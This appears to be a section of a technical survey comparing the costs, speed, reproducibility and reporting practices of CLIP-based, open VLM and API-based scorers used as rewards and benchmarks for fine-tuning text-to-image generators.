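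The prices below assume a GPU costs $2 an hour and an API charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. These are illustrative round numbers, not any company's list prices. If each API score uses 1,200 input tokens (1,000 for the picture and 200 for the prompt and instructions) and 10 output tokens for the answer, a thousand scores cost 1.2 × $1 + 0.01 × $5 = $1.25.

| | CLIP-based scorer | Open VLM scorer | Proprietary model |
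|---|---|---|---|
| Example | PickScore | HPSv3 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Parameters | 633 million (image encoder) | about 7 billion | undisclosed |
| GPU memory | just over 1 GB for those weights | 16.0 GB at peak | none |
| Speed | about 150 pictures per second (estimate, A100) | 11 pictures per second (RTX PRO 6000) | depends on the API's limits |
| Price per thousand scores | $0.004 | $0.05 | $1.25 |

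The API price depends heavily on image size. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) notes that Qwen3-VL, an open model, can use up to 16,384 tokens for one image. At the assumed rates, a thousand scores at that size would cost $16.63. Shrinking the images reduces the price but can hide small defects.

### Two worked budgets

The first budget is for ranking ten generators on 1,000 prompts. Each generator makes one picture per prompt, or 10,000 pictures in all. The second is for fine-tuning a generator on 300,000 pictures in groups of eight. Comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons per prompt in the first and 28 per group in the second. Each API comparison includes two pictures, so a thousand comparisons cost $2.25 with a short answer and $3.70 with a 300-token critique.

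| Method | Ranking ten generators | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | $0.04 | $1 |
| HPSv3 | $0.49 | $15 |
| UnifiedReward, score only | $5.60 | $167 |
| UnifiedReward, score with a brief reason | $17 | $500 |
| API, score only | $12.50 | $375 |
| API, score with a critique | $27 | $810 |
| API, every pair in one order, no critique | $101 | $2,363 |
| API, every pair in both orders, with critiques | $333 | $7,770 |

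The UnifiedReward figures assume that one GPU handles one request at a time, so batching would lower them.

Most of these amounts are too small to determine the choice of scorer for ranking. Generating the pictures alone would cost about $10 at 1.75 seconds each, the A100 time in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*. Comparing each generator with a single reference generator is a cheaper way to use an API. It takes 9,000 comparisons, or 18,000 if each pair is shown in both orders, and costs $40.50 without critiques. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses Gemini 3.5 Flash this way to compare each fine-tuned checkpoint with the original generator on 1,000 prompts.

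In fine-tuning, judging can cost more than everything else combined. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* cites an estimate by the owner of Flow-GRPO's code that training on GenEval takes about 2,000 A800 GPU-hours, or $4,000 at the assumed rate. Scoring with HPSv3 would add less than 1% to that, while using an API model to compare images in both orders and write critiques would nearly triple the total. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* uses Gemini 3 Flash to judge every pair in both orders, but it does so to train a language model that chooses an image generator's settings, not to fine-tune the generator.

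The same GPU-hours could instead be used for best-of-n selection. Choosing the best of 16 pictures takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, compared with 1.75 seconds for one picture from a fine-tuned generator. Fine-tuning for 2,000 GPU-hours therefore saves computation only after about 267,000 prompts. A newer method needs about 90 H100 GPU-hours. Even if each H100 hour counts as three A100 hours, that method would break even after about 36,000 prompts.

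### What a slower judge adds to training

Measured training times differ much less than the prices per judgement, because generating pictures and updating the generator take most of the time. Wang and colleagues, in their UnifiedReward-Flex experiments, fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on 32 H200 GPUs with different rewards:

| Reward | Seconds per step | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 59.39 | 62.18 |
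| PickScore | 102 | 58.63 | 58.76 |
| HPSv3 | 103 | 57.98 | 61.14 |
| UnifiedReward | 109 | 60.87 | 66.25 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 124 | 68.89 | 68.20 |
| UnifiedReward-Flex | 143 | 73.95 | 69.62 |

Replacing PickScore with HPSv3 adds one second per step, and replacing it with UnifiedReward-Flex adds 41 seconds. Over 1,000 steps, the 32 GPUs would use about 907 GPU-hours with PickScore and 1,271 with UnifiedReward-Flex, not counting any separate GPUs for the judge. The extra 364 GPU-hours are worthwhile for developers who want images to follow prompts better, since PickScore lowered both benchmark results. Developers who mainly want attractive images have less reason to switch, because these two benchmarks mostly measure whether an image matches its prompt.

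The relative increase in time is smaller for video, where generation takes longer. For the generator Wan2.1, a step took 285 seconds with VideoReward and 336 seconds with UnifiedReward-Flex, or 18% longer.

### Batching and reward servers

Batching means scoring several pictures in one pass, so the GPU doesn't have to read the model's weights from memory again for each picture. This saves time when the calculation itself is short. A generative judge finishes some answers before others, so serving software can add new requests to the batch as places become free. *VRPRM* (2025) uses such a server to run a model that scores steps of reasoning. The model writes its own reasoning about an example once, then reuses it when scoring each step, and the software restricts each score to a single token, 0 or 1.

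Reusing rubrics saves time in a similar way. *RewardVerse* (2026) measured 1.7 seconds per video on an H20 GPU without a rubric and 2.0 seconds with one. The rubric depends only on the request, so ten candidate videos for the same request can share it. If writing the rubric takes the whole extra 0.3 seconds, sharing it reduces the average to 1.73 seconds per video.

A reward server runs the scorer on separate GPUs, which leaves more memory for the generator and lets several training machines share one copy of the scorer. The server can also score the first images in a batch while the generator makes the rest. If generating a batch takes 100 seconds and scoring it takes 40, overlapping the two could cut the total from 140 seconds to close to 100. A server that returns only scores can't support reward backpropagation, which also requires the gradient.

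### Distilling an expensive judge

In distillation, a cheaper model is trained to imitate an expensive one. UnifiedReward-Flex is partly distilled, since it was first trained to imitate GPT-5.2. At the assumed prices, the 45,000 judgements of image pairs in its training data would cost $167 with 300-token critiques. Comparing every pair of the fine-tuning budget's pictures once, with the same kind of critique, would cost $3,885. Training and running the smaller model cost extra, but the developer can use it for many runs.

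A small reward model can score nearly as well as a much larger one. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, UnifiedReward-Flex scored 64.6% with 2 billion parameters, 68.5% with 4 billion, 69.2% with 8 billion and 69.9% with 32 billion. At 16-bit precision, the 4-billion version's weights take up about 8 GB and the 32-billion version's about 64 GB. The 4-billion version is therefore a sensible choice unless a gain of 1.4 points justifies eight times the memory.

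Distillation can also avoid decoding pictures. Liang and colleagues trained a critic that works directly on noisy latents. It computed its predictions in 10 seconds, compared with 28 to 35 seconds for critics built on CLIP, BLIP or HPSv2.1, which need decoded pictures. The critic doesn't replace the original scorer, which still has to rate the finished pictures.

Using an untuned VLM removes the need to train a scorer. *PromptEcho* (2026) takes its rewards from Qwen3-VL-32B and needs no preference labels. The developer can switch to a better VLM when one appears, but must budget for a large model in every run.

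A distilled scorer inherits its teacher's biases, and it may fail on images from newer generators. Agreement with the teacher is a poor test of the scorer because it shows only that the imitation worked. Before using an API's judgements as training data, developers should check whether the provider's terms allow it.

### Filtering with a cheap scorer first

In a cascade, a cheap scorer discards most candidates and an expensive judge compares the rest. Comparing every pair of 16 pictures in both orders takes 240 judge calls, which would cost $0.89 per prompt with critiques. If PickScore first keeps the four highest-scoring pictures, comparing them takes only 12 calls, which cost about $0.04.

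The judge can't recover a good picture that the filter has discarded. PickScore sometimes scores an attractive picture above a faithful one, so filtering is riskiest for prompts with many requirements. Developers can measure the loss by having the judge compare all 16 candidates for 100 prompts and counting how often the picture it ranked first was among PickScore's top four. If that happens for only 70% of prompts, keeping eight candidates may be safer, and comparing them takes 56 calls instead of the 240 needed for all 16.

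Another kind of cascade sends only the pairs with close scores to the expensive judge. Suppose HPSv3 scores every pair, and the 30% with the smallest score differences go to an API. The API bill falls by 70%. If HPSv3 is right on 85% of the pairs it decides and the API on 65% of the difficult ones, the combined accuracy is 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 65% = 79%. A scorer can be wrong even when the score difference is large, so the developer should also send the judge a random sample of those pairs.

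Filtering saves little time if the judge is already fast. In the best-of-16 procedure, the VLM takes about 0.6 of the 28.7 seconds per prompt, so even a filter that took no time would save only about 2%. Stopping weak candidates early saves more because it shortens generation. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* found that early stopping reduces the compute time of best-of-16, but not enough to match the fine-tuned generator.

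Cascades are harder to use in fine-tuning because GRPO needs a reward for every picture in a group, including those the filter discards. If the discarded pictures all get a low reward, the generator is trained against the filter as well as the judge, and it can exploit the weaknesses of both.

### Getting the same result again

Downloaded weights stay the same, but a company can change or withdraw a model it offers through an API. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* retrained its models with PickScore as the preference reward for a release that other researchers can reproduce. The published win rates still depend on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with GPT-5.4 as a second judge, so the evaluation will remain harder to repeat than the training.

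Fixed weights don't guarantee identical results either. On the ImageReward test set, Ma and colleagues, who built HPSv3, measured 67.5% for MPS and 66.8% for HPSv3. Liu and colleagues, who built DiNa-LRM, measured 66.4% for MPS and 67.0% for HPSv3, which reverses the order. Differences in image processing, software or the handling of the test pairs could explain this. A one-point lead between scores from different papers is therefore very weak evidence that one scorer is better.

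A generator's benchmark scores also vary between papers. The original FLUX.1-dev scored 61.30 on UniGenBench in the Pref-GRPO paper, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, and 59.39 in the UnifiedReward-Flex paper, which used an evaluator based on Qwen3-VL-32B. The new judge probably accounts for part of the difference, but the model's GenEval score also changed, from 62.92 to 62.18, even though GenEval's judge is a fixed object detector.

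Generative judges add randomness because they sample each token. In the *GenArena* tests, the results of comparisons sometimes changed from run to run, even though comparisons were the more repeatable format. Always choosing the most probable next token removes most of this variation, but small numerical differences, such as those caused by a change in the server's batch size, can still change an answer.

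Developers can detect changes in an API model by regularly having it judge the same set of about 200 picture pairs. They need to allow for some judgments differing between runs by chance. If two runs on the same day disagree on 6% of pairs and two runs a month apart disagree on 15%, the difference is about three standard errors, so the model or its settings have probably changed. Developers should then rescore the older pictures instead of combining old and new results.

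How a program prepares the input can matter as much as the model. HPSv3's 448 × 448 input has about 19% as many pixels as a 1024 × 1024 picture. *RadAG* (2026), which uses scorers to guide image generation, cuts prompts to 35 tokens for ImageReward, so requirements after that point can't affect that score. Rewording a VLM judge's instructions can also change its scores.

The same paper is a good model for reporting. It names the exact revision of the PickScore weights, the numerical precision, the software versions and the GPU. It also explains that its timings include decoding the picture but leave out loading the models. A paper that relies on an image scorer should report:

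- the checkpoint and revision of an open model, or the full version name of an API model and the dates of the calls
- the complete instructions, the sampling settings and the rule for ties
- the order of the pictures in comparisons, and whether the judge saw both orders
- the size and file format of the pictures, how the program resized them, and any limit on prompt length
- numerical precision, software versions, GPU and batch size
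- the number of calls, tokens and GPU-hours, including repeated and failed calls
- how often repeated runs disagreed
- results from at least one scorer with downloadable weights

Publishing the images and raw judgements is the best protection against losing access to an API model, because other researchers can then check the calculations and score the same images with a different judge.

A licence can rule out an otherwise suitable scorer, as HPSv3's licence does for commercial use. The scorer's weights, backbone, training data and code may have different licences, so developers should check each one.

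### How far replacement has gone

Seedream, ByteDance's image generator, is the clearest case of replacement. The *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) states that Seedream 2.0 used CLIP as its reward model and Seedream 3.0 uses VLMs. The reward is the probability of the answer "Yes", as in *RewardDance*, and the report states that larger VLMs made better reward models.

Reports on other leading generators describe what their scorers rate more clearly than how they work:

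| Generator | Reported reward |
|---|---|
| HunyuanImage 3.0 (2025) | proprietary reward models for separate aspects of quality |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 (2026) | several models trained on separate sets of human preferences |
| Lens (2026) | rubrics with explicit criteria |

The *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) also names SRPO as a training method. SRPO's developers introduced it with CLIP-based scorers, but that doesn't show which scorer HunyuanImage used. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) lists the match between image and text among its rewards. The *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* adds aesthetics and portrait fidelity, and reports that fine-tuning raised the generator's Elo rating for text-to-image generation by 78 points. *Lens* (2026) uses rubrics because they give training explicit, structured criteria. All three generators have moved towards several specialised rewards,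 but these descriptions don't show that all of them have abandoned CLIP.

Research papers still commonly use CLIP-based scorers as both rewards and metrics. In May 2026, Liang and colleagues trained generators on CLIP similarity, HPSv2.1 and PickScore. In October, *VaLoP* used HPSv2 to guide image generation and also reported PickScore and ImageReward. In November, *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models*, by Zhou, Xie and colleagues, reported a rise in HPSv2 from 28.23 to 30.93 as a headline result. *RadAG*, also from November, used PickScore as a reward.

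CLIP-based scorers remain in use partly because they take little compute, which matters especially for methods that need a gradient at many steps of generation. They also let researchers compare a new method's PickScore with results from earlier papers. Readers still have to check the version and scale of the scores they compare. Liang and colleagues report HPSv2.1 scores such as 0.364, while Zhou and colleagues report HPSv2 scores on a scale about 100 times larger.
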